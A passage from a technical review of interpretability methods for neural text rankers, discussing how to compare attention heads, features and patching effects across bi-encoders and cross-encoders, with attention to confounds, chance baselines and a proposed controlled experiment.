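so every dictionary for the first embedder yields one for the second, with the same activations. But this is true of any dictionary, including those that differ only because of their random seeds, so the translation can't tell us which entries are real units of either model. With a nonlinear translator, even the sum needn't carry over. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) aligns embedding spaces with linear transformations, which makes it a more natural tool for moving dictionary entries between embedders.

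Real translations are also inexact. At a cosine of 0.87, about 24 per cent of a vector's squared length lies outside the translated direction, and that part could contain a feature that separates similar passages. A successful translation doesn't show how either network produced its embedding.

A causal test could match an autoencoder entry in one retriever to its counterpart in another, by correlating activations or by translating its direction. Researchers would then remove both and check whether the same passages lose rank for the same queries, and whether they lose more than when random directions of equal size are removed. None of the experiments described here does this. Kang, Park and Clavié, each with colleagues, applied one method to several retrievers and compared how well the dictionaries preserved or supported retrieval, while Jha and colleagues scored translations of whole embeddings.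 The results make shared features plausible, but they don't yet identify one that plays the same causal role in two separately trained retrievers.

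## What must be held constant when two rankers are compared?

Chen and colleagues found heads in TAS-B that link repeated words within a passage, and Lu and colleagues found heads in a MiniLM cross-encoder that link query words to passage words. The two rankers differ in type, but also in size, training and *backbone* (the pre-trained model each started from). Any of these differences could explain why the heads behave differently. To isolate the effect of ranker type, a researcher would have to change the type and keep everything else fixed.

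### What the existing comparisons change

The table lists the rankers from the main patching, attribution and probing studies. The eight BERT-family rankers share an uncased WordPiece vocabulary and bidirectional attention. Most rankers in the table were trained on MS MARCO.

| Ranker | Type | Backbone and layers | Fine-tuning | Score comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAS-B | Bi-encoder | DistilBERT, 6 | MS MARCO, imitating other rankers | [CLS] |
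| DistilBERT (multi-qa) | Bi-encoder | DistilBERT, 6 | Question-answer pairs from many sources | [CLS] |
| MiniLM (multi-qa) | Bi-encoder | MiniLM, 6 | Question-answer pairs from many sources | [CLS] |
| DistilBERT (MS MARCO) | Bi-encoder | DistilBERT, 6 | MS MARCO | Mean of all tokens |
| BERT (MS MARCO) | Bi-encoder | BERT-base, 12 | MS MARCO | Mean of all tokens |
| MiniLM cross-encoder | Cross-encoder | MiniLM, 12 | MS MARCO, undocumented loss | [CLS] |
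| MonoBERT-base | Cross-encoder | BERT-base, 12 | MS MARCO, InfoNCE | [CLS] |
| MonoBERT-large | Cross-encoder | BERT-large, 24 | MS MARCO, binary cross-entropy | [CLS] |
| RankLlama and similar | Fine-tuned LLM | Llama or Pythia, 32 or 40 | MS MARCO | Last token |
| Llama, Qwen, Mistral | Prompted LLM | Their own, 28 or 32 | None for ranking | Answer or attention |

Comparisons between rankers of the same type are not much better controlled. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff illustrate the effect of pooling with the two DistilBERT models other than TAS-B, but those two also differ in training data. TAS-B and the mean-pooled DistilBERT model would be a better pair, since both started from DistilBERT and were trained on MS MARCO, though their losses may differ. The cross-encoders that Vast and colleagues compared differ in loss as well as in size or pre-training.

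The training objective matters when two rankers are compared. In *Building Better Encoder-only Cross-Encoders*, Morand, Vast and colleagues (2026) trained 162 cross-encoders, combining nine backbones, six training objectives and three random seeds. Switching to a better objective improved ranking about as much as moving up one size class. The comparison of MonoBERT-base with MonoBERT-large therefore mixes the effects of objective and size, which can be equally strong, at least on ranking quality. Nobody has measured whether the objective changes a ranker's internal mechanisms as much as size does.

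### Features inherited from BERT

When two rankers share a backbone, a feature that appears in both may come from the backbone. If it does, finding it in both rankers is closer to one observation than to two.

DistilBERT is a particularly clear case, because its developers at Hugging Face didn't start it from random weights. Their published script fills its six layers with copies of layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11 of BERT-base and leaves the heads in their original order. Further training then changed the copies, but head 5.3 of a DistilBERT ranker still descends from BERT's head 11.3. The published results can therefore be lined up by descent:

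| Head in a DistilBERT ranker | Ancestor in BERT-base | Result for that position in a ranker built on BERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 (gender) | 11.3 | Carries the gender difference in the BERT bi-encoder |
| 5.11 (gender) | 11.11 | Carries the gender difference in the BERT bi-encoder |
| 0.9 (term frequency) | 0.9 | In MonoBERT-base's top ten by neuron integrated gradients |
| 1.6 (term frequency) | 2.6 | In the same top ten, and stands out in the attention analysis |
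| 2.3 (term frequency) | 4.3 | Seems to detect exact matches in MonoBERT-base |

Shared ancestry is a much better explanation of the gender result than coincidence, although Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff don't propose it. They suggest that the mechanisms generalise, because the patterns recur across architectures, sizes and training datasets. But four of their five models descend from BERT-base. Two heads drawn at random from the twelve in BERT's last layer would be numbers 3 and 11 only once in 66 draws. The routes listed for the fifth model, MiniLM, include only one last-layer head, 5.11, and a single head drawn at random would be number 3 or 11 one time in six.

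The term-frequency rows are more speculative. If three heads were drawn at random from BERT-base's 144, at least two would fall in MonoBERT-base's top ten about 1 per cent of the time. The overlap is less surprising than that, however, because seven of those ten heads are in the first four layers, as are two of the three ancestors. Nobody has tested the connection. If it holds, the heads in TAS-B and MonoBERT-base could be doing the same thing. A head that attends to identical tokens anywhere in its input would link repeated words when given only a passage, and query words to passage words when given both texts.

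Matching heads by label alone would have produced a wrong match here. MonoBERT-base also has a head 1.6 in its top ten, but the script doesn't copy BERT's layer 1, so TAS-B's head 1.6 doesn't come from that layer.

Rankers can also inherit a feature without copied weights. MiniLM's vectors are half as wide as BERT-base's, so its developers couldn't copy BERT's layers directly. But they trained it to imitate a larger model's attention, which could pass on a feature such as attending to identical words.

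### Separating inheritance from learning

The easiest test is to examine the backbone before ranking training. If BERT's head 2.6 already attends to repeated words, ranking training didn't create that behaviour, though it may have made the score depend on it. An untuned BERT can even serve as a poor bi-encoder, because the dot product of two [CLS] vectors can be computed without training it to measure relevance. Choi and colleagues' work on IDF suggests that ColBERT inherited the IDF information in its input embeddings but learned the link between [CLS] attention and IDF in its last layer.

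A researcher can also repeat the pre-training from new random weights. If the same kind of head appears at a different position, its position depends on the random seed, but BERT's design and training text reliably produce that kind of head. Changing only the fine-tuning seed can't show this, because every copy starts from the same pre-trained weights. Pre-training is expensive, but Google has released the MultiBERTs, 25 BERT-base models pre-trained with different seeds, which a researcher would only need to fine-tune.

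An unrelated backbone provides the broadest test. Among Morand and colleagues' backbones, ELECTRA has BERT-base's shape and the same kind of vocabulary, but its pretraining task was spotting replaced words instead of predicting hidden ones. RoBERTa has the same shape but a different vocabulary and more training text. Ettin, a family based on ModernBERT, also encodes word positions differently and limits some attention to nearby tokens. A feature that recurs in all of these can't come from BERT's weights. It could still come from MS MARCO, and ruling that out would require a ranker trained on other data.

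### Queries that one ranker selected

Two rankers should receive identical query-passage pairs, and those pairs should not be selected using either ranker's output. The TAS-B experiments fail the second condition, because Chen and colleagues kept only the 100 queries, out of about 6,800, whose TAS-B scores changed most. Lu and colleagues then used the resulting 10,000 pairs to build their diagnostic sets for the MiniLM cross-encoder.

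Selecting queries by one ranker's response can make two equally sensitive rankers look different. Suppose both rankers' responses to an extra query word have the same mean and spread over queries, follow a bell curve, and correlate at 0.5. If the 100 queries with the strongest TAS-B responses were selected from 6,800, TAS-B's responses to them would average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, while the other ranker's would average only about 1.3. TAS-B would seem to respond more strongly, and selecting the queries by the other ranker's responses would reverse the result.

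The choice of word may add to the problem. Chen and colleagues write that they drew the query word at random. Van Marken and Petcu, who reused the queries and words, write that the chosen word is the one that changes the score most on average, a criterion that avoids common words. If their description is right, the set favours both the queries and the words to which TAS-B is most sensitive. They also point out that this selection depends on the task, yet the same queries were used whether words were added at the end, added at the beginning or repeated up to eleven times.

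The heads found in each model are still valid, since patching shows what they do on these pairs. Using one set of queries for both rankers also removes one difference between the studies. But the results can't show how much either ranker relies on term frequency in ordinary searches. A random sample of queries would avoid the bias. If too few of them produce a measurable effect, the researcher could select queries by a property that no ranker determines, such as the IDF of the added word.

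### Matching the edit and the tokens

Every ranker must be given the same kind of edit in the same place. In TAS-B, moving the extra word from the end to the beginning reverses the sign of the main heads' effects. If one ranker is tested with the word at the end and another with the word at the beginning, a difference between them could be due to position alone.

Adding the same word at the same place can give two rankers different inputs. A word can be one token in one vocabulary and three in another, and vocabularies also differ in whether they preserve case. Every BERT-family ranker in the table uses a vocabulary that ignores case, so "nyc" in the query "average snowfall nyc" exactly matches "NYC" in the passage. RoBERTa's vocabulary preserves case, so a test of exact matching in BERT becomes a test of similar but non-identical tokens in RoBERTa.

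Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff had related problems within a single model family. "Maternity" is one token in their models, but "paternity" is several, so they padded the shorter version with a filler. To give "9 triggers of hair loss" a neutral word in the position of "male" or "female", they wrote "9 triggers of adult hair loss", which narrows the topic slightly. They also removed documents in which the gendered word was part of a name. Reusing the dataset with another vocabulary requires repeating these checks. If 80 per cent of the pairs line up in each of three vocabularies, and the failures are independent, about 51 per cent line up in all three.

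Length limits can also remove an edit. Morand and colleagues cut every passage to 256 tokens, so a word added to the end of a longer text would never reach their rankers, and the patching test would correctly show no effect. Few MS MARCO passages are that long, but news articles often are. Because vocabularies split text differently, one ranker may also receive an article's last sentence while another doesn't.

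Matched inputs should include natural text as well as artificial edits. Van Marken and Petcu warn that passages with many copies of one word are probably unlike anything in TAS-B's training data. Two rankers might differ on such passages but handle ordinary repetition alike. Lu and colleagues produce more natural repetition by replacing pronouns with the query word, although GPT-4o wrote the sentences. Human-written passages would be better still, but pairs of them rarely differ in only one property. A sound replication would use edited pairs to identify the cause and natural pairs to check that the same components matter in ordinary text.

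### Checking the behaviour before looking for its cause

Before patching, a researcher should establish that each ranker responds to the property. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff did this by plotting the score differences between gendered and neutral versions for all five models. Almost any substitution shifts the score a little, so the check would be stronger if a change from "parents" to "mothers" were compared with a control edit of similar size unrelated to gender.

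The share of pairs that show the behaviour is a result too, and it can vary widely, as it did for TAS-B when van Marken and Petcu kept repeating a query word. If two rankers obey an axiom on 92 and 61 per cent of the same pairs, and a researcher filters the pairs separately for each, the rankers are compared on different inputs. Keeping only the pairs on which both rankers obey the axiom would leave between 53 and 61 per cent of them. The researcher should report results for this common set and for all pairs, since the exceptions may reveal a difference between the mechanisms.

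### A proposed design with 18 rankers

The design proposed here, which nobody has carried out, combines two backbones, three ranker types and three fine-tuning seeds, for a total of 18 models. The backbones are BERT-base and ELECTRA-base, because both have 12 layers, 12 heads per layer, 768-dimensional vectors and about 110 million parameters. Their similar vocabularies also make it easy to give both the same token sequences. The ranker types are a cross-encoder, a bi-encoder that uses [CLS], and a late-interaction model.

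All 18 rankers would be trained on the same MS MARCO queries, relevant passages and negatives, with the same loss. InfoNCE is suitable because it needs only one score per passage, however the ranker computes it. Bi-encoder training often also uses the relevant passages of other queries in the batch as negatives. The design leaves these out because they would give bi-encoders extra training examples.

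| Comparison | What stays the same | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Three seeds, same backbone and type | Everything except chance in fine-tuning | Variation between training runs |
| Bi-encoder and late-interaction model, same backbone | Separate encoding, data and loss | The rule for comparing the texts |
| Bi-encoder and cross-encoder, same backbone | Starting weights, data and loss | Reading the texts together, including the scoring step this requires |
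| BERT and ELECTRA, same type | Shape, data and loss | Pre-training |
| Each ranker and its untuned backbone | Starting weights | Ranking training |

If heads that link identical words appear in all nine BERT rankers and none of the nine ELECTRA rankers, the cause would be something in BERT's pre-training. If they appear in all six cross-encoders and no other model, the cause would be the ranker type. If they appear in all 18 rankers, checking the untuned backbones would show whether ranking training created the heads or both backbones already had them.

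With only three seeds, a feature that develops in half of all training runs will still appear in all three about one time in eight. Two backbones are too few to support a claim about BERT-like models in general. Adding nine more rankers based on RoBERTa or Ettin would test whether the results hold with a different vocabulary.

The computation is manageable. Testing all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs in each of the 18 rankers would take about 2.6 million patched runs.

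Equal training conditions may suit one type of ranker better than another. If a late-interaction model selects the negatives, for example, they will be passages that are hard for such a model but perhaps easier for a cross-encoder. The bi-encoders may also rank worse than TAS-B, whose developers chose a training method to suit bi-encoders. A researcher should therefore report ranking quality for all 18 rankers and repeat the main tests on a few well-known ones, to check that the findings apply to models people use.

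### Which of these rankers already exist?

Morand and colleagues released all 162 of their cross-encoders. The three seeds each of BERT and ELECTRA trained with InfoNCE could supply six of the 18 models. For the InfoNCE runs, they used 10,000 MS MARCO queries and drew seven negatives for each from ColBERTv2's top 500 passages. The other 12 rankers would have to be trained on the same data with the same limits on text length. Each of Morand and colleagues' runs took less than 20 hours on one Nvidia H100, so if the other types take no longer, training the 12 would take at most 240 hours on one H100.

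Training hyperparameters and checkpoint selection need particular care. Morand and colleagues set the learning rate and batch size by size class, so BERT and ELECTRA, which belong to the same class, share both settings. But for each model they kept the checkpoint that performed best on small samples of the BEIR datasets, so two models may have trained for different numbers of steps. A new study should apply the same selection rule to every ranker and report how many steps each one trained for.

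Researchers can already use the collection to answer some narrower questions. It includes MiniLM and BERT-base cross-encoders trained with the same loss and negatives, which removes one of the main uncertainties in Vast and colleagues' comparison. The two still differ in width and pre-training. Comparing the collection's three BERT models trained with InfoNCE could also show how much the [CLS] results for MonoBERT-base depend on the seed.

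The six objectives are less useful for studying the effect of the loss, because most of them also differ in their training examples. Binary cross-entropy and the hinge loss, which penalizes a gap below a set minimum between the scores of a relevant and a non-relevant passage, use the same random triplets, so comparing them isolates the loss. Comparing either with InfoNCE changes the negatives as well as the loss. When Morand and colleagues trained with the hinge loss on hard negatives from ColBERTv2, it matched a more elaborate method that learns from a large language model's rankings, and beat it outside the training domain. They conclude that the quality of the negatives is at least as important as the loss.

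The four Ettin models don't isolate a single variable either. The number of layers rises from 7 in the smallest to 22 in the largest, the heads per layer from 4 to 12, and the vector width from 256 to 768. A trend across these models would show that a feature changes with scale, but not which of the three causes the change.

Ettin could also help connect these results with LLM rerankers, because it includes decoders that match its encoders. Fine-tuning an encoder and a decoder of the same size on the same passages would come much closer to isolating the effect of attention direction than comparing MiniLM with Llama. The two would still differ in pre-training task, since the encoder learns to fill in hidden words and the decoder learns to predict the next one.

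## How can layers, heads and effects be compared across rankers?

Two rankers trained on the same data with the same loss still have no common numbering for their heads and no common unit for their scores. To compare them, a researcher has to decide which parts correspond, choose how to measure an effect in both, and estimate how much agreement chance alone would produce.

### Relative depth

The simplest way to match layers across rankers is by *relative depth*, the layer number divided by the last layer's number. The first layer is then at 0 and the last at 1, however many layers the model has. The table gives relative depth in brackets for the three cross-encoders that Vast and colleagues compared.

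| | MiniLM | MonoBERT-base | MonoBERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads that seem to match identical words | 4.9 (0.36), 7.9 (0.64) | 3.0 (0.27), 4.3 (0.36) | 11.13 (0.48), 15.13 (0.65) |
| Layer where [CLS] becomes predictive | 7 (0.64) | 3 (0.27) | 18 (0.78) |

Heads 7.9 and 15.13 are at almost the same relative depth, but this is weak evidence that they correspond. MiniLM's layers are 0.09 apart, so any depth is within 0.05 of a MiniLM layer, and most of those layers contain a matching head. The other pair, 4.9 and 11.13, are more than one MiniLM layer apart.

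The second row shows that layers at the same relative depth can have different functions in different models. At a relative depth of about 0.64, MiniLM's [CLS] vector is just starting to separate relevant from non-relevant passages. At that depth, the [CLS] vector in MonoBERT-base has already separated them for several layers, while the one in MonoBERT-large won't start to for another three.

The depth at which a ranker represents something also depends on the test passages. When Vast and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis to separate relevance levels, accuracy rose at a later layer for hard negatives than for random ones, and at a still later layer outside the training domain. Two rankers that work at the same depth could therefore seem to differ if they are tested on different passages.

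Relative depth is still useful for deciding where to look. It works well for DistilBERT, where the true correspondence is known because its developers copied its six layers from BERT-base. Each copy's relative depth differs from its original's by less than 0.04. Language models that share no weights provide similar evidence. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to extract features from Pythia, a 12-layer transformer, and Mamba, a 24-layer network with no attention heads. The best match for a feature in layer $l$ of Pythia was usually near layer $2l$ of Mamba.

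### Matching heads by what they do

A more direct method is to compare what heads do on the same inputs. A researcher patches each head on a fixed set of diagnostic pairs and records the change in score for each pair. These changes form the head's *profile*, and heads in two rankers are candidates for the same role if their profiles are highly correlated. The invented example below uses four edits, but a real profile would have hundreds of entries.

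| Edit to the passage | Ranker A, head 4.9 | Ranker B, head 2.6 | Ranker B, head 4.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query word added at the end | 0.40 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Query word added at the beginning | 0.35 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Related word added | 0.10 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Unrelated word added | 0.00 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The profile of A's head 4.9 has a correlation of 0.99 with that of B's head 2.6, but only 0.17 with that of B's head 4.9. B's changes are several times larger, but this doesn't affect the comparison because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

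The choice of edits matters more. If every pair added a query word at the end, most heads that respond to repetition would have similar profiles, because some words change the score more than others regardless of which head carries the signal. The set should therefore include edits whose results would differ between the candidate roles, such as adding a related word to distinguish exact from semantic matching.

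Wang and colleagues matched features in a similar way, but used activations instead of patching effects. They ran Pythia and Mamba on a million tokens and, for every Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature with the most similar activations. As baselines, they ran the same comparison between two Pythia models trained from different seeds, and between two sets of autoencoders trained on one Pythia model.

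| Comparison with the first Pythia model | Average correlation of the best match |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Pythia trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Same Pythia model, autoencoders trained from another seed | 0.81 |

Most of the gap between 0.74 and 1 also appears when the architecture stays the same, so 0.74 does not by itself show that the architectures differ considerably. The comparison slightly favours Mamba, since its 24 layers offer twice as many candidate features as Pythia's 12. A study of rankers also needs a reference value from models with the same architecture. If matching heads in two cross-encoders trained from different seeds have profiles that correlate at 0.8, a correlation of 0.75 between a cross-encoder and a bi-encoder would be high.

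Simple features also match better than complex ones. Wang and colleagues found that feature pairs with correlations close to 1 mostly respond to a single token, while many features with a broader theme had best-match correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Exact-matching heads should therefore have closer counterparts across rankers than semantic-matching heads, even if both roles recur equally often.

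Similar activations or attention patterns don't guarantee a similar effect on the output. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues studied how Pythia models complete the sentence about John and Mary in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). One type of head lowers the probability of words that have already appeared. In the GPT-2 circuit from earlier research, these heads made the right answer less likely, but in Pythia they make it more likely by suppressing the wrong name. A profile of patching effects would show this difference if the researcher keeps the sign of each effect.

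### When several heads share the work

Heads can't be matched one by one if one ranker uses a single head for a task that another splits among several. Parry and colleagues may have seen this when they added query words to the same passages for a bi-encoder and a cross-encoder. Several heads in the cross-encoder responded consistently, mostly in the final layers, while the effects in the bi-encoder were spread over many heads and none stood out.

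Suppose that patching one head of ranker A closes 0.60 of the score gap. In ranker B, patching any one of three heads closes only 0.10, but patching all three together closes 0.60. Comparing single heads would miss the mechanism in B. Trying every set of three isn't practical, because a ranker with 144 heads has 487,344 such sets.

Tigges and colleagues avoided this search by defining groups of heads by function. A head joined a group if it scored above 10 per cent on a test of the relevant behaviour and ablating it made the correct answer less likely. They then divided the group's combined effect on the next step of the computation by the effect of ablating every component that could influence that step. This ratio was generally above 50 per cent in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70 per cent for the heads that produce the answer.

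The ratios stayed fairly stable during training even when individual heads changed roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 copied the correct name to the output for part of training, then suddenly stopped, and other heads took over. A list of head numbers from one checkpoint would have been wrong for the next, although the model was using the same method. Two rankers fine-tuned from different seeds could likewise use the same method with different heads.

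A researcher could define a matching head in a ranker as one that gives identical tokens much more attention than other tokens of similar frequency. This definition works for both bi-encoders and cross-encoders.

The groups of heads need not be the same size. Tigges and colleagues found that larger models had larger circuits, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between model size and circuit size on four tasks. But a larger group may have a larger effect just because it contains more heads, so researchers should compare each group with random groups of the same size from the same layers.

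All the models in that analysis belong to the Pythia family and share their training data, and the tasks are simple enough for small models. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions. Ranking is probably such a task, since rankers can use shared words, related meanings or signs of non-relevance to give a passage the same rank.

### Predicting the effect of new interventions

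Even a close match between profiles describes only the pairs that the researcher used to find it. A stronger test is to fit a mapping between two rankers on some inputs and use it to predict what an intervention will do on others. For two groups of matching heads, this could work as follows:

1. Add a query word to many passages, and record how the output of each group changes in its own ranker.
2. Fit a linear function that converts the changes in ranker A into the changes in ranker B.
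3. Take a new passage, record the change in A, convert it, and add the result to the group's output in B while B processes the unedited passage.
4. Compare B's new score with the score after patching in the group's own output from the edited passage.

If B's own patch raises the score by 2.0 and the converted change raises it by 1.8, the mapping reproduces most of the effect. But a mapping that always returned the average change might do nearly as well, because the average change itself raises the score. The researcher should repeat step 3 with a change recorded on an unrelated passage. If that raises the score by 1.7, only 0.1 of the 1.8 depends on what A computed for this passage.

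The new inputs should also include new kinds of edit. A mapping fitted to words added at the end of a passage could be tested on words added at the beginning, on deletions and on related words. The effects of TAS-B's main heads change sign when the added word moves to the beginning, so if the mapping predicted this reversal in another bi-encoder, that would be strong evidence of a shared mechanism. None of the ranking studies described so far included such a test.

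A related method compares each ranker with an explicit algorithm instead of with another ranker. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a measure called *interchange intervention accuracy*. The researcher changes a variable in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change inside the network, and checks how often the two outputs agree. An accuracy of 1 means every intervention had the predicted result. For a ranker, the variable might be the number of times "snowfall" occurs in a passage. Because a ranker outputs a continuous score, the researcher could check whether the ranker and the algorithm put the passages in the same order after the change.

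### Can more than one circuit be right?

Comparing the circuits found in two rankers assumes that each ranker has only one circuit to find. Méloux and colleagues tested this assumption on networks small enough to examine every possible explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They found many parts of this network that could compute XOR perfectly without the rest, and several valid interpretations for each part. When they started from candidate algorithms instead, two different algorithms each had an interchange intervention accuracy of 1 in more than one place in the network. The usual criteria therefore didn't identify a unique algorithm or location.

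It is unclear how far the XOR result applies to rankers. XOR has only four possible inputs, while an explanation of a ranker has to fit thousands of passages and so has many more chances to fail. But a ranker also has far more components, so many more explanations could fit. A 12-layer ranker has too many circuits to list them all and check.

If several circuits fit each ranker equally well, two researchers could report different circuits for two rankers that work in the same way. They could also report similar circuits for rankers that work differently, because a search procedure biased toward certain kinds of heads would tend to return them from any ranker. Testing each explanation on both rankers is therefore better than comparing each ranker's best explanation. If ranker A's circuit, translated into groups of heads, predicts the effects of interventions in ranker B as well as B's own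 circuit does, the difference between the published circuits is weak evidence that the rankers work differently.

Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation has to be unique. If the purpose is to predict or control a model, any explanation that makes this possible may be enough. That standard suits someone who wants to change how much weight a ranker gives to a word, but a claim that two rankers share a mechanism needs a stricter one, since otherwise almost any two successful rankers might count as sharing one.

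### Choosing a measure of the effect

Suppose two rankers score the same five passages, and a researcher patches one head in each ranker while that ranker scores the third-ranked passage. Ranker A gives the other four passages scores of 104, 101, 95 and 92, and ranker B gives them 6.2, 5.8, 5.3 and 5.0. Adding the query word to the third passage would raise its score from 98 to 102 in A and from 5.5 to 6.0 in B. The table shows the effect of each patch.

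| Measure | Ranker A | Ranker B |
|---|---|---|
| Score before and after the patch | 98 → 100 | 5.5 → 5.9 |
| Raw change | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Share of the score gap closed | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Raw change divided by the standard deviation of the five original scores | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Rank | 3 → 3 | 3 → 2 |
| nDCG, if this is the only relevant passage | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.63 |

The raw change is five times larger in A, but B has the larger effect on every other measure. Raw changes in a dot product and in a logit have no common unit, so they can only be compared within one ranker. Even the outputs of two cross-encoders may need converting before they can be compared. MonoBERT has one output for "relevant" and another for "non-relevant", and only the difference between them affects the prediction. A patch that raises both by 1 leaves the prediction unchanged, so that difference should be compared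 with MiniLM's single logit.

The share of the gap closed removes differences in score scale between rankers, but also hides how much each ranker responds to the edit. A head that closes 0.80 of a tiny gap may have no practical importance. Dividing the raw change by the standard deviation of the scores for the same query preserves the size of the response, if both rankers score the same list of passages. It seems sensible to report both measures.

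Rank changes can be compared across rankers without a common score scale, but they depend on how close the scores of neighbouring passages are. If A's second passage had scored 99 instead of 101, the same patch would have moved the third passage up. Changes in nDCG also depend on relevance judgements, so swapping two equally relevant passages doesn't change it. Both measures show whether a component matters for the search results, but they are too coarse for tracing a mechanism.

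nDCG also needs a correction for chance before researchers compare losses. The formula that Lu and colleagues fitted to MiniLM's scores kept 88 per cent of the model's mean nDCG@10 (0.451 out of 0.510), but random features alone reached 0.350. Measured from that baseline, the formula kept $(0.451-0.350)/(0.510-0.350)=63$ per cent of the improvement over chance. A different set of passages would have a different random baseline, so two uncorrected percentages can't be compared.

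A good result on one measure also doesn't guarantee a good result on another. In the same experiment, BM25 matched MiniLM's scores much less closely than the formula did but had a higher nDCG.

Probe accuracy belongs in a separate column of any comparison because it doesn't measure an effect on the ranker's score. A linear probe also has more ways to fit MonoBERT-large's vectors, which have 1,024 coordinates, than MiniLM's, which have 384. Reducing both sets of vectors to the same number of dimensions and repeating each test with shuffled labels would make the comparison fairer.

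### How much agreement would chance produce?

Eight of the ten MiniLM heads that Vast and colleagues ranked highest by neuron integrated gradients are among the 13 matching heads that Lu and colleagues found by path patching. If someone drew ten of MiniLM's 144 heads at random, the expected number of matching heads would be

$$10\times\frac{13}{144}\approx 0.9$$

The chance of drawing eight or more is about 1 in 70 million.

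This figure overstates the evidence, because neither method draws heads at random. A shared preference for the early and middle layers would make little difference, however. Randomly drawing as many heads from each layer as the gradient method selected raises the expected overlap only to 1.1.

A more serious problem is that both methods look for heads that affect the score. If most heads in MiniLM barely affect ranking, any two reasonable methods will exclude them and choose from the same small set. The table shows how the calculation changes if only some heads matter and all 13 matching heads are among them.

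| Heads that the ten could come from | Expected matching heads | Chance of eight or more |
|---|---|---|
| 144 | 0.9 | 1 in 70 million |
| 30 | 4.3 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 6.5 | 17% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The overlap is good evidence that both methods find important heads, but weaker evidence that the gradient method specifically finds matching heads. Because both methods were applied to the same ranker, the overlap isn't evidence that the heads recur in another.

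Functional matching needs its own baseline, because the best of many candidate heads will have a fairly high correlation even when none is a true match. If a head's profile covers 100 independent pairs and another ranker has 144 unrelated heads, the highest of the 144 correlations will average about 0.26, or about 0.57 with only 20 pairs. A researcher can measure the baseline by shuffling the order of the pairs in one ranker's profiles and repeating the whole matching procedure.

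### Uncertainty, negative results and fixed thresholds

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that a component's exact patching effect also varies widely between inputs, and that small changes in the data or settings can produce very different circuits. Fast approximations of patching add further error. The paper recommends that researchers routinely report how stable their circuits are.

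The simplest way to check how consistently a ranker's heads are selected is to resample the queries, repeat the analysis many times and report how often each head is selected. Resampling individual query-passage pairs would make the results look too certain, because pairs that share a query tend to give similar results. The TAS-B test set has 10,000 pairs but only 100 queries. If the effects of two passages for the same query correlate at 0.2, the set estimates the average effect about as precisely as 480 independent pairs would.

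Testing more queries doesn't make up for having too few models. Suppose the matching group closes 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 of the score gap in three bi-encoders trained from different seeds, and 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85 in three cross-encoders. The average difference is 0.15. With only three models of each type, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.08 to 0.38, so the experiment doesn't establish a difference between the types. If the researcher instead treated 1,000 pairs per model as independent observations, the interval could be as narrow as 0.13 to 0.17, but it would apply only to these six models and couldn't be relied on for a seventh.

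Confidence intervals also make negative results easier to interpret. Suppose a researcher decides in advance that a group of heads that closes less than 0.10 of the gap doesn't count as a recurrence. An interval from 0.01 to 0.06 is then evidence that the feature is absent or unimportant in the new type of ranker. An interval from −0.05 to 0.40 is inconclusive because it includes both zero and values well above 0.10. The researcher should also run the same code on a ranker known to have such heads, since a misplaced filler or a truncated passage can make a real effect disappear.

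Researchers have to fix the threshold before they see the results because many choices are defensible. Lu and colleagues used a 30 per cent cut-off for single heads, whereas Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance. A researcher who tried five thresholds and reported the best one could raise the chance of a false positive from 5 per cent to as much as 23 per cent if the five results were independent. In practice the results would overlap, so the increase would be smaller, but readers couldn't tell by how much.

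Selecting the top ten heads takes 7 per cent of the heads in MiniLM but less than 3 per cent in MonoBERT-large, and it returns ten heads even when none in the ranker has the function under study. A threshold based on a minimum effect can return no heads, so it allows the replication to fail. The researcher could set that threshold on one ranker, publish it with the diagnostic pairs and the code, and apply it unchanged to the others.
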